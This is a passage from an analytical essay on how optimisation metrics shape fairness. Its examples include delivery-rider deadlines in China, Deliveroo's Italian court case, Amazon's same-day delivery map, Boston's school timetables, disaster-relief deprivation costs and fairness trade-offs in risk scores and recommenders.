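Many riders earned more on the platforms than in other jobs. One who had made at most 5,000 yuan a month delivering for KFC earned about 10,000 at Meituan before 2017, working roughly nine hours a day. His income later fell, and in one month after the pandemic began he made less than 7,000, which may still have been more than he made in his best month at KFC. Sociologists who studied riders in Wuhan found that monthly pay of 10,000 yuan became rare as platform subsidies ended and more riders joined.

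Customers benefit too, though perhaps more from predictability than from speed. The news report *骑手不需再为等灯延时买单* (韩, 2026) argues that they need an accurate, predictable arrival time more than an ever faster one. Someone who knows dinner will take 40 minutes can shower first. A 25-minute estimate that is often off by ten minutes is less useful for planning.

Fast delivery can also change what customers want. A man in Shanghai told Renwu that he used to watch a 45-minute television episode while he waited for his food. Once deliveries regularly took 26 minutes, he found a wait of just over 30 minutes unbearable and called the rider five times.

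### From fines to points

The day after Renwu's article appeared, Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility and longer time limits in bad weather. Ele.me let customers choose to wait another five or ten minutes, which critics saw as shifting responsibility to customers.

In 2021 the Chinese government demanded better pay and insurance for riders, and told platforms to deal with algorithms that in effect encouraged dangerous riding. That September, Meituan partly disclosed how it sets delivery times. One change gave customers a time range instead of an exact minute, but Caixin Global's *Meituan offers glimpse into how takeout delivery times are set* (2021) noted that it was unclear whether this would help with unsafe or unrealistic routes. Two months later, more than a dozen riders told Seow and Zhang (2021) that little had changed. One had delivered a meal exactly on time but lost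 half his earnings for the job because a glitch recorded him as late.

China's national rules on recommendation algorithms, issued at the end of 2021, require work-scheduling platforms to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve how they assign orders and set hours, rewards and penalties. In 法治日报's *外卖配送实施“等灯停表”服务 专家建议建立标准和兜底机制为骑手“松绑”* (2026), the lawyer Qi Wenyang says the Supreme People's Court has since allowed workers to argue that an algorithmic work rule doesn't bind them, or to claim compensation, if the rule doesn't make reasonable allowance for obeying traffic law.

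The platforms were slower to end fines for lateness. Meituan ended them for its dedicated riders in 2022 and promised in December 2024 to end them for all riders by the end of 2025, according to TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024). Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* reports that Ele.me agreed with riders' representatives in September 2025 to phase out the fines. On 26 November 2026, China's official trade union federation announced that both platforms had fully abolished them.

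Meituan and Taobao have replaced delivery fines with points. City News Service's *Delivery Fines End at Meituan and Taobao, but Points Still Pressure Riders* describes a Meituan card modelled on the points system for driving licences. Riders lose points for being late, and those who fall below the required score must take training or face suspension. Taobao riders reported that they get longer and less desirable trips when their scores are lower.

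Whether points are gentler than fines depends on how often a rider is late. A rider with plenty of points may lose nothing for one late delivery, whereas the old system took half the fee. But if a low score adds five minutes to each of a rider's 30 daily trips, the rider spends an extra two and a half hours a day riding, which could easily cost more in lost earnings than a few fines. The platform can truthfully report that it no longer deducts money for lateness, even though riders who are often late still earn less as a result.

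Regulators have also pushed for more openness. In January 2026 they issued a trial list of practices that algorithms on everyday-service platforms must avoid. 經濟通's *美團、攜程等平台承諾持續優化算法機制並保持透明度，包括展示價格變動原因等* summarises 13 changes that Meituan announced in May. Meituan said it assigns orders according to how well they fit a rider's route and how likely they are to be late, without regard to age or sex. Riders can look up such explanations in the app, but they can't tell from a list of factors how much one late order will hurt their chances of getting the next good one.

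### Stopping the clock at red lights

On 31 July 2026, Meituan and the police in Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, began a trial in which the delivery clock stops while a rider waits at a red light. Meituan previously allowed for these waits using past data and predictions. It now combines live traffic-light data with the rider's location, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026). The waiting time is added to the time limit for every order the rider is carrying.

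Extending the delivery deadline by the time a rider waits at red lights removes much of the incentive the deadline creates to run them. A rider who waits 90 seconds at a light arrives 90 seconds later but has 90 more seconds to deliver, so they have the same margin as a rider who runs it. Running the light still lets a rider start the next job 90 seconds earlier, and riders who are paid per order have a reason to value that time even when no deadline is close.

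By 25 August, riders' red-light violations in urban Suzhou had fallen by 27.5% and their accident rate by 12.4%, according to IT之家's *美团“红灯停表”单均补时 63 秒登上热搜，已覆盖 1847 万笔订单*. But that was less than four weeks into the trial, and the report includes no comparison with a similar city. Meituan also restricts orders for riders who repeatedly break traffic rules, so the red-light pause may not explain all of the improvement. The pause extends the delivery time by only about a minute per order on average. The reported totals also conflict, with 25.86 million orders covered by mid-November but 18.47 million in a December announcement.

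To get extra time for red lights, Meituan's riders must keep the app's navigation open so that it can confirm they are waiting at one. In 北京日报's *“红灯停表”让守规矩的骑手不再“吃亏”* (2026), a rider with ten years' experience points out that many veterans know the streets and never use the navigation, so they may not know about the feature. Fairer time limits therefore require closer tracking, and riders who don't want or need the navigation don't get the extra time.

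A less noticed promise may do more to break the feedback loop. In August 2026 Meituan, Taobao and JD told regulators in Beijing and Shanghai that they would assume an average speed of no more than 15 km/h for electric bikes when they calculate delivery times. At that speed a 3 km ride takes 12 minutes. Many of the scooters in Renwu's investigation could reach 40 km/h, which would cover the distance in four and a half minutes without stops. Under the cap, the software must allow at least 12 minutes for the ride, however many faster rides it records. The platforms also promised that late orders caused by slow restaurants would not affect riders' service scores, according to 尹 (2026), in *多家平台将率先在京落地“红灯停表”*.

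Customers can still put pressure on riders who are on time. The manager of Meituan's Beijing trial told Han that the pause changes the company's deadline for the rider but not the estimate shown to customers. In a screenshot in Renwu's article, the customer expected the meal at 19:12, but the rider had until 19:45. Meituan says it may show customers when their rider is waiting at a light, which could prevent some angry calls.

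### One number for every absence

In Italy, the British delivery company Deliveroo used a score to decide which riders could choose their shifts first. According to *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021), Deliveroo predicted how many riders it would need in the coming week and opened that number of places for booking. Riders with the highest scores could book from 11 a.m., the next group from 3 p.m. and the rest from 5 p.m., when they had to choose from whatever was left.

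The score had two parts:

- **Reliability** went down when a rider booked a shift but didn't log in within its first 15 minutes. Riders could cancel without penalty up to 24 hours before the start.
- **Participation** measured how often a rider was available at the busiest times, from 8 p.m. to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays.

Both measure something useful. If ten riders fail to appear on a Saturday evening, customers wait longer and the remaining riders have to rush. But suppose three riders each book ten shifts and miss one. The first has flu, the second is on strike and the third has overslept. All three worked 90% of their shifts, and changing the weight Deliveroo gives that percentage can't distinguish between them, because it doesn't include the reason for an absence.

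The participation score has a similar fault. A parent who looks after children at weekends may work dependably on Tuesdays and still score badly. A low score could also reinforce itself. If other riders have taken all the weekend evening places by 5 p.m., riders in the last group cannot book the shifts that would improve their scores.

Three local trade unions challenged the system in December 2019, and the Court of Bologna ruled in their favour at the end of 2020. Italian law forbids indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Protected characteristics include "belief", which the court interpreted to include trade union views. Deliveroo's rule didn't mention strikes, but because it applied the same penalty to every late cancellation and missed shift, it put riders at a disadvantage when they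 acted on their union views by striking.

Deliveroo replied that strikers could protect their scores by logging in without making deliveries. The court rejected this because strikers would have to travel to their work area to log in, which defeats the purpose of withholding their labour. Once the unions had presented evidence suggesting discrimination, the company had to show that its conduct was not discriminatory, but it offered no evidence of how the algorithm worked.

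The unions also raised illness and childcare, but the court based its finding of discrimination on strikes. It ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the decision. According to the employers' organisation IOE, Deliveroo argued that the case no longer mattered because it had stopped using the system on 2 November 2020.

A witness revealed that Deliveroo could already protect a rider's score after an accident during consecutive shifts or a fault in the app. The algorithm's "blindness", as the unions called it, was in this respect a choice, because the company was able to treat some absences differently and had not done so for strikes or illness.

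If the company asked every rider to explain an absence, sick riders might have to disclose medical details, and the company would acquire a list of strikers. It could instead ignore a few absences per month. This would also excuse the rider who overslept, but that may be acceptable if the company no longer has to investigate the sick and striking riders.

### Explanations and human review

A rider can't challenge a score without knowing how the company calculates it. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million over the systems it used to direct and assess couriers. Shift Project's *Business Model Red Flags* lists the company's failures of transparency and privacy, and its poor safeguards around algorithmic decisions. Data protection law let the regulator act on these failures without first proving that the system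 discriminated against a particular group.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms across the industry to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, and to explain the main factors behind those decisions. Platforms must also regularly assess the effects of these systems, with workers' representatives involved. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and have a person review it.

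The directive also bars platforms from using personal data to predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, including the right to take collective action. This separate ban would apply to a company that responded to the Bologna ruling by trying to predict which riders would strike.

Human review helps only if the reviewer can see what the score leaves out and has the power to change the result. A reviewer who sees only "90% reliable" can't tell whether a rider had the flu or was careless, any more than the software can. Human managers may also increase the pressure on riders. Meituan's software stopped sending orders to a rider who already had 12, but during storms station managers could assign more by hand, up to 26 in one station. In Germany, by contrast, human dispatchers at Deliveroo and Foodora watched orders in real time and helped solve problems, according to a study cited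 in Wood's *Algorithmic Management* (2021). Wood also cautions that research on algorithmic management consists mostly of qualitative case studies, so nobody knows how typical either arrangement is.

For riders who count as employees, the directive also forbids platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on them or endanger their health. A deadline that gets shorter whenever riders break the speed limit would be an obvious candidate for this ban. Self-employed riders have the rights to explanation and review but not this protection, so a rider's legal status still matters a great deal.

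Employment terms can also change riders' incentive to hurry. In 2021 Just Eat Takeaway agreed with Italian unions to move about 4,000 riders from self-employment, paid per delivery, to contracts with guaranteed wages and sick leave. Shift Project reports that this has made riders less dependent on the number of deliveries they make. A rider on a fixed hourly wage earns nothing extra by running a red light, but a manager could restore the pressure to hurry by disciplining riders who fall behind, as Amazon does with workers in its warehouses.

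## Fairness and suffering as terms in logistics objectives

Riders and pickers bear much of the burden of fast delivery, but a logistics plan also determines who gets served and when. Amazon did not account for fairness between neighbourhoods when it chose where to offer same-day delivery. Boston's school district tried to include fairness in its bus and school timetables, and researchers in disaster relief have proposed treating human suffering as a cost alongside fuel.

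### Where Amazon offered same-day delivery

In April 2016 Bloomberg published maps of where members of Prime, Amazon's paid delivery scheme, could get free same-day delivery. Every member paid $99 a year, but in cities including Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live where Amazon offered the service, according to MIT Technology Review (2016). Business Insider reported that the Bronx was the only New York borough without it, while Seattle, Amazon's home city, had it everywhere.

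Amazon said it had started with ZIP codes where many people were already Prime members. "Demographics play no role in it. Zero," said Craig Berman, an Amazon vice president. Bloomberg found no evidence that the company used race to decide where to deliver, according to GeekWire. The Map Room's *Amazon, Race, and Same-Day Delivery* adds that driving distance to the nearest warehouse also mattered.

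Berman may have been right about the formula, but a formula that doesn't use race can still divide service along racial lines. Suppose two areas have 10,000 households each, and an evening delivery round costs $300 in each. Prime members make up 40% of households in the first area and 15% in the second. If 2% of members order something each day, the first area gets 80 parcels at $3.75 each and the second gets 30 at $10 each. A company that serves only areas where a parcel costs less than $6 to deliver will leave out the second. If the first area is mostly white and the second mostly Black, the rule excludes mostly Black households because membership is lower in their area, for reasons such as income.

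The exclusion can also make the data seem to support it more strongly. Prime is worth less without same-day delivery, so some members in the second area may cancel. If a fifth of them do, a round there would carry only 24 parcels, at a cost of $12.50 each.

Amazon offered same-day delivery in the ZIP codes on every side of Roxbury, a Boston neighbourhood that is about 59% Black, but in none of Roxbury's own three, according to Boston Magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury*. Distance is a poor explanation for the exclusion, since vans that can reach all the surrounding areas can presumably reach Roxbury too.

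Amazon could have prevented such gaps with a constraint, such as a rule to serve every ZIP code within the outer edge of its delivery area. In the invented example, the second area would cost $120 a day more than the company's limit allows. Planners could apply the rule without data on race. Boston's mayor and Senator Ed Markey demanded much the same thing, and on 26 April Amazon agreed to cover the whole city, according to Atlanta Black Star's *Amazon Same-Day Delivery Only Available in White Areas*. The Map Room notes that the company later announced an extension to other excluded areas.

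Including a neighbourhood in a delivery area doesn't guarantee fast delivery, though. In December 2024 the District of Columbia sued Amazon over its service to two ZIP codes, 20019 and 20020, which include the neighbourhoods of Anacostia and Deanwood. Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* (2024) reports that about 48,000 Prime members live there. The District alleges that in June 2022 Amazon secretly stopped using its own vans there and switched to carriers it knew were often slower, such as the US Postal Service.

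In 2021 more than 72% of Prime packages in these two ZIP codes arrived within two days. By 2023 the rates had fallen to 25% and 24%, although the rate for the whole District had risen to more than 74%, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8 ZIP Codes*. A manager who watched only the citywide rate would have seen an improvement. If the two ZIP codes received a tenth of the city's packages, a rate of about 79% elsewhere would be enough to bring the citywide rate to 74%.

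The District brought these allegations under consumer protection law, so its case is about deception. The attorney general accepts that companies may change their operations to protect their employees, but says they must tell customers when service gets worse. Amazon could therefore lose, pay damages and disclose the slower service without sending its vans back. That would protect residents from paying for service they don't get, but it wouldn't guarantee them equal service.

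### Boston's buses and school bells

Boston's public schools spent $120 million on buses in 2016, more than a tenth of their budget. In 2017 the district held a competition with $15,000 in prizes for software to plan bus routes and school start times, known as bell times. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won both parts.

Their routing software assigns students to stops, joins stops into routes and then assigns a bus to each route. It allowed the district to cut its fleet by 7% that summer, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) reports that the district dropped almost 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. Boston kept the software's routes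 even after it gave up on the new bell times.

Bell times are harder to plan because they determine how often a district can reuse each bus. If three schools start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, one bus may be able to serve them all. If they all start at 8:30, the district needs three buses. A district can't know what a timetable will cost without planning the routes for it. Ito writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that Boston had wanted for decades to change its start times but couldn't find a way to do it without tripling the cost.

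The MIT team designed its model to start high schools later, because early starts deprive teenagers of sleep, and to get young children home before dark. The timetable was also meant to suit students with special needs, cost less and share the popular start times more fairly between racial groups. According to the law professor Ellen Goodman's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*, in The Regulatory Review, administrators said these goals had taken priority over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system".

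The timetable that followed changed the hours of 105 of the city's 125 schools (WBUR, 2017). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would predict something like this, since the objective left out stability.

The plan did well on the goals it included, but it affected older and younger children very differently. The first row below comes from Education Week (2019) and the others from WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017).

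| Students | Old timetable | Planned timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary students starting after 8 a.m. | 27% | 94% |
| White elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 10% | Just under half |
| Latino elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 27% | Just under half |
| Black elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 31% | Just under half |

The racial gap in early starts would have nearly disappeared among elementary students, but more of them in every group would have had to start early. Across all ages, about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the time most parents wanted. Under the old timetable, only 39% of white students, the best-served group, started then. Elementary students could fare worse while the overall share rose because high schools had taken many of the popular times.

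The superintendent, Tommy Chang, told parents that the result was more balanced "because race was not used as a factor", but The Regulatory Review says the model followed district guidelines on narrowing the gap between white and minority students. If Chang was right, ignoring race made Boston's timetable more balanced but had the opposite effect on Amazon's map. This could happen because a formula without race gives similar results across groups only if the factors it uses, such as Prime membership or a school's age range, are also similar across them.

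### Why Boston withdrew the timetable

Boston announced the new school hours in December 2017, nine months before they were due to start. Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 a.m. instead of 9:30, and some children would have finished at 1:15 p.m. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and parents came to a meeting with signs such as "Students are not widgets". Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that it had caused "more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". By withdrawing the plan, the district gave up as much as $15 million a year in savings.

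Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had signed a newspaper article criticising the plan. He changed his mind after the designers showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the school population. Ito came to think privileged families had blocked a plan that was better for most people, while families who would have gained took less notice.

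The photograph shows only people who were able to attend a meeting, so it is weaker evidence of who objected than it looks. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the branch and two other groups argued that parents of colour are more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, so the same early finish would be harder on them. Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother of five, told the school committee that she couldn't afford after-school programmes.

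Suppose a parent works until 5 p.m. and pays $10 an hour for care. A child who finishes school at 1:15 needs 3.75 hours of care a day, which costs about $188 for a five-day week. That is 6% of a weekly household income of $3,000 but 31% of one of $600. The district's measure would be the same for both families because their children have the same school hours.

Goodman describes three things equity could have meant in Boston: sharing the unpopular start times equally, sharing the disruption equally, or giving families different hours according to their needs. The district's figures mostly support the plan by the first standard, whereas the NAACP appealed to the third. QUEST, a parents' group, asks in *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times* whether a plan is good just because it distributes hardship equally. Formal definitions of fairness can conflict more sharply than this, but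 in Boston people disagreed even about what the formula should count.

Dropping the plan also preserved an unequal timetable, in which Black elementary students were three times as likely as white ones to start before 8 a.m. The teachers' union welcomed the withdrawal but said it would be difficult news for schools that finished after 4:10 p.m. and for families who had wanted later high school hours.

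Many parents also objected to how the district made the decision. It held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people through these and other outreach, but families learned how the plan would affect their own school only when it was nearly final. A parent quoted in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS Parent* said, "you can't have equity without an equitable process". The Boston Globe later published a simulation that let readers change the priorities and see the trade-offs. Ito thought it would have helped to have this from the start, and that parents who understood the goals would have preferred the new timetable. Nobody tested that, and Goodman thinks too many families may have found the changes unacceptable however well the district explained them.

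The district could have asked the MIT team to include stability in the objective, for example by adding a penalty for each school equal to the square of the number of minutes its start time moves. Moving six schools by 20 minutes each would then add a penalty of 6 × 20² = 2,400, while moving one school by two hours would add 120² = 14,400, although both involve 120 minutes of change. The software would avoid the largest shifts unless they greatly improved the rest of the objective, but it would probably also preserve more of the old inequality.

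San Francisco made smaller changes in 2021. Its school district, SFUSD, reports that 48 of 127 schools kept their start times and only 15 moved by an hour or more. Delarue's *Later school start times need not blow up transportation budgets* describes how optimisation tools helped the city adopt later starts and cut bus costs. The comparison with Boston is only suggestive, because a new California law required later starts for middle and high schools and San Francisco began with a different timetable.

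### Putting a cost on waiting

A proposal for disaster relief also relies on a penalty that grows faster than the delay. When a shop delivers late, its customers can go elsewhere, so the delay costs the shop money. After an earthquake, people often have no other source of water, and their thirst doesn't appear in a relief agency's accounts. Software that minimises only transport costs will therefore choose a plan with long waits whenever it is cheaper, unless a constraint limits them.

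Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues (2013), in *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*, proposed that relief planners minimise social cost instead:

social cost = transport cost + deprivation cost

Deprivation cost is the economic value of the suffering people experience because they lack a good or service. It rises faster the longer they go without. An extra hour without water matters little to someone who drank this morning, but it could be dangerous for someone who last drank two days ago.

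Suppose a lorry has to bring water to two towns. When it leaves, the larger town has 300 people who have been without water for 12 hours, and the smaller has 200 who have been without it for 48. The lorry reaches its first stop after 6 hours and its second after 12, whichever town it visits first. For simplicity, let each person's deprivation cost, in cents, be the square of the number of hours they have gone without water when the lorry arrives.

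| | Larger town first | Smaller town first |
|---|---|---|
| Transport cost | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Total hours waited, over all 500 people | 17,400 | 18,000 |
| Deprivation cost | $8,172 | $7,560 |
| Social cost | $9,172 | $8,760 |

Going to the larger town first is cheaper and reduces total waiting, because it spares more people the extra six hours. But the people in the smaller town would then wait 60 hours instead of 54, and those last six hours are the most harmful. Once the planner includes deprivation cost, the lorry goes to the smaller town first.

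The decision depends on how the planner values the waiting. If the rate were 0.3 cents instead of one cent, the smaller town's advantage would shrink from $612 to about $184, less than the $200 in extra transport costs, and the lorry would go to the larger town first. *Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics* (Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras, 2016) includes the value of waiting in models for distributing critical supplies after a disaster, when planners face such choices in many places at once.

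### Estimating the curve

Holguín-Veras and colleagues later tried to estimate deprivation costs through contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something with no market price. Cantillo, Serrano and colleagues, in *Discrete choice approach for assessing deprivation cost in humanitarian relief operations*, instead infer the cost from people's choices. For example, if people are as likely to choose water now for $10 as water in 12 hours for $4, they value avoiding the delay at $6. Repeating this for different delays gives points on the curve.

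People who answer such questions at home may not know how they would feel after two days without water. Their answers also depend on what they can afford. Suppose the people in the smaller town suffer just as much but are poorer, so they would pay only a third as much to avoid each wait. If the planner used each town's own answers, the deprivation cost would be $3,372 with the larger town first and $3,672 with the smaller town first. The lorry would go to the larger town first, and the people in the smaller town, who had already waited longest, would wait even longer because they were poorer. Using one curve for everybody avoids this, but the planner then has to decide whose answers it should reflect.

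The shape of the deprivation cost curve matters as well as its height. Suppose five people are stranded in a hamlet that only a $2,000 helicopter flight can reach. Under the squared formula, their deprivation cost doesn't reach $2,000 until they have waited 200 hours (more than eight days), by which time they could be dead. A realistic curve for water would rise far more steeply. Planners may also want a firm limit on how long anyone can wait, since a faster delivery somewhere else can't make up for a death.

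If a planner leaves suffering out of the objective, the software treats it as worth zero dollars. Some people will still object to any price on suffering because persons don't have a price. A less objectionable method is to minimise deprivation first and use transport cost only to choose between plans that are equally good for the people waiting. This removes the exchange rate between dollars and thirst, although the planner still has to compare one person's thirst with another's. The method also works less well when money is short, because an agency that spends heavily to save one town an hour of waiting may have no fuel for another town the next day.

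Local officials could exploit the formula too. If longer waits bring earlier deliveries, a mayor has a reason to report that the water ran out sooner than it did. A relief agency might catch this by checking with other sources, but that takes time.

Relief workers may also have priorities that the models don't represent. *Humanitarian logistics optimization models*, a review by Rodriguez Espindola, found that only 10% of the articles involved practitioners in modelling decisions. It also found a major gap between the objectives in the literature and the priorities of practitioners in Mexico. Fewer than 22% of the articles introduced new methods for getting results in a reasonable time, and a relief planner may have to choose a route before a more careful model has finished running.

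## Whether a metric can capture fairness

Boston's families disagreed about what would make a school timetable fair, and a much simpler plan can cause the same disagreement.

Suppose a company delivers groceries from one depot. Three-quarters of its customers live in area A and a quarter in area B, and the company has three possible plans.

| Plan | Wait in area A | Wait in area B | Average wait per customer |
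|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 35 minutes | 40 minutes | 36.25 minutes |
| 3 | 42 minutes | 42 minutes | 42 minutes |

A company that minimises the average wait picks plan 1. One that minimises the longest wait picks plan 2, under which nobody waits more than 40 minutes. One that insists on equal waits picks plan 3, although everyone in both areas would get their shopping sooner under plan 2.

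The company could combine these aims by minimising the average plus some weight times the gap between the areas. Plan 1 then scores best if the weight is below about 0.18, plan 2 if it is between 0.18 and 1.15, and plan 3 if it is higher. Penalising long waits more heavily also requires a choice, because plan 1 scores best if the company squares each wait before averaging, but plan 2 does if it cubes them. A combined metric can represent a compromise, but someone still has to choose which compromise it represents.

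### Proofs that fairness criteria conflict

The best-known dispute over fairness metrics concerns COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made the software, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, because similar proportions of the Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

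Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. For any group,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, and PPV is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk.

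In the data, p, the share of defendants who reoffended, was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose that in both groups 60% of those rated high-risk reoffend (a PPV of 60%) and the score misses 30% of reoffenders. The false positive rate must then be 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. When p differs between groups, a score with the same PPV for both can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates, unless it produces no false positives.

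Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in either group who receive a score of 70%, 70% turn out to have the property in question.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
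- **Balance for the negative class:** people who lack it also get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the property is equally common in both groups. Even approximately meeting them requires being close to one of those cases. The result holds for human judges as well as software.

Neither proof applies directly to delivery routes. Both concern predictions about people who either have a property or lack it, whereas the grocery plans involve no predictions about customers and so can't produce false positives. Perfect prediction would also end the conflict over risk scores, but a grocery company that knew every journey time exactly would still have to choose between the three plans, because each van can only be in one place at a time.

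The proofs apply to some predictions inside a recommender. Kleinberg and colleagues mention adverts for professional football. If fewer women than men are interested, a calibrated model may give a woman who wants to see the advert a lower score than an equally keen man. But whether she sees it also depends on what else is competing for the space, and the theorem doesn't cover that competition.

### Sharing attention among creators

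Rankings have conflicts of their own because items near the top of a list get more attention than those further down. Researchers call an item's share of that attention its exposure. A musician with little exposure has little chance of finding an audience, however good the music is.

*Equity of Attention* (2018) proposes that the attention an item gets should be proportional to its relevance, or how well it suits the search. If two songs have relevance scores of 0.51 and 0.49, and the top place in a list gets 70% of the attention and the second place 30%, a trivial difference in relevance gives one song more than twice the attention. The paper therefore adds up attention over many lists. If the first song leads in 105 lists out of 200 and the second in the other 95, they get 51% and 49% of the attention.

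Other metrics compare groups of creators. Two of those in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) are the ratio of the groups' average exposure and the ratio of their exposure per unit of relevance. Suppose artists on big labels have an average relevance of 0.4 and independent artists 0.2. If both groups get equal average exposure, the independents get twice as much per unit of relevance. If exposure is proportional to relevance, the independents get half as much exposure as the artists on big labels. No ranking can equalise both measures unless the groups are equally relevant on average. A platform could also satisfy either measure by giving all the independents' exposure to one artist, so it also matters whether a metric compares groups or individuals.

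Adding up exposure over time creates a loophole, as *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) points out. A platform could make up a jazz pianist's missing exposure by showing her to people searching for heavy metal. Her total would be correct, but she would gain few listeners. The paper instead sets a target for each search, which a platform can meet by shuffling the equally relevant items at the top.

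Relevance is also hard to measure without bias. Platforms often estimate it from clicks and ratings, which depend on what they showed users. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) notes that such data don't show how users would have responded to other recommendations.

### When fair exposure costs users something

A platform can give niche films more exposure by recommending them to everybody, but many viewers will then get films they don't want. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) uses this example to show how a measure based only on exposure can conflict with user satisfaction.

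The size of the conflict depends on how much tastes differ. Suppose 100 listeners each get one song, and all of them value artist A's song at 10 and artist B's at 6. Dividing the listeners equally between the artists lowers total satisfaction from 1,000 to 800. If half the listeners have the opposite taste, the platform can divide them equally and still give everyone their favourite. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024) reports experiments in which diverse preferences eased the conflict.

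Recent work tries to help creators without making users much worse off. In simulations for *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, the recommender showed users pairs of creators to compare, in a chosen order. This improved fairness between individual creators without lowering user satisfaction. Satisfaction meant the quality rank of the best creator each user followed, so the result doesn't show how real users would feel.

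*Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) tested a system designed to serve creators on a platform where they upload over four million videos a day. The researchers set aside 2% of exposures for the system and treated user satisfaction as a constraint. Satisfaction did not fall, but they measured it only by daily active users and watch time.

### Measuring a contested concept

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many disputes about fairness metrics are disputes about values. Fairness is an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people understand it in different, sometimes conflicting ways depending on the context. On this view, the rules that pick the three grocery plans measure different ideas of fairness. If engineers present the choice between them as a technical matter, customers will find it harder to have a say.

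Jacobs and Wallach want designers to state which understanding of fairness a metric represents and then test how well it does so. The gap in delivery times, for example, leaves out prices and failed deliveries. If area B's customers still complain of worse service after the gap closes, the company should find out what the metric has missed.

They also treat the consequences of using a measurement as part of its validity. A company that must close the delivery gap could slow down deliveries to area A, as plan 3 does. This would reduce the gap to zero without making anyone better off than under plan 2.

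A fairness check can also miss the main problem if the system predicts the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach describe an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that selected American patients for extra care. The software used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for their needs. But Black patients' care had cost less than that of white patients with similar needs, because Black patients had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients the software selected were Black. If it had predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, a check on those predictions alone would have found nothing wrong.

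*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) offers a test for this kind of error. An algorithm that fails the test may have been built to predict the wrong quantity, even if its fairness scores are good. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) finds that researchers often start measuring unfairness before they have defined it for the setting. The problem extends beyond fairness. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many tests of AI systems still lack evidence that they measure what they are supposed to.

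### What the formula leaves out

Better definitions of fairness may not be enough. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that computer scientists' habit of isolating a system from its surroundings can make their efforts to make it fair ineffective or even harmful. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarises several of the "traps" the paper describes.

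The framing trap is to model too little of the situation. Boston's planners modelled buses and school hours, but parents also had to arrange work and childcare. The portability trap is to reuse a solution in a setting where it doesn't fit. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) reports that practitioners found it hard to adapt ready-made fairness toolkits to their own systems.

The formalism trap, which matters most here, is the failure to see that fairness can depend on procedure and context, and that people must be able to contest it. Suppose twenty riders want ten good shifts. One manager draws names from a hat in front of everybody. Another gives the shifts to ten friends, who are the same ten riders the draw would have picked. Any metric based only on who got the shifts will give both managers the same score, but the other ten riders have good reason to object to the second manager's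 choice.

A company could also measure procedure, for example by counting how many riders appeal and how often reviewers change the decision. But few appeals might mean either that riders trust the system or that they have given up on it. If the company sets a target for answering appeals quickly, reviewers can meet it by rejecting appeals without reading them. I think Selbst and colleagues' argument shows that outcome metrics are incomplete, though they can still be useful.

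### What metrics can still do

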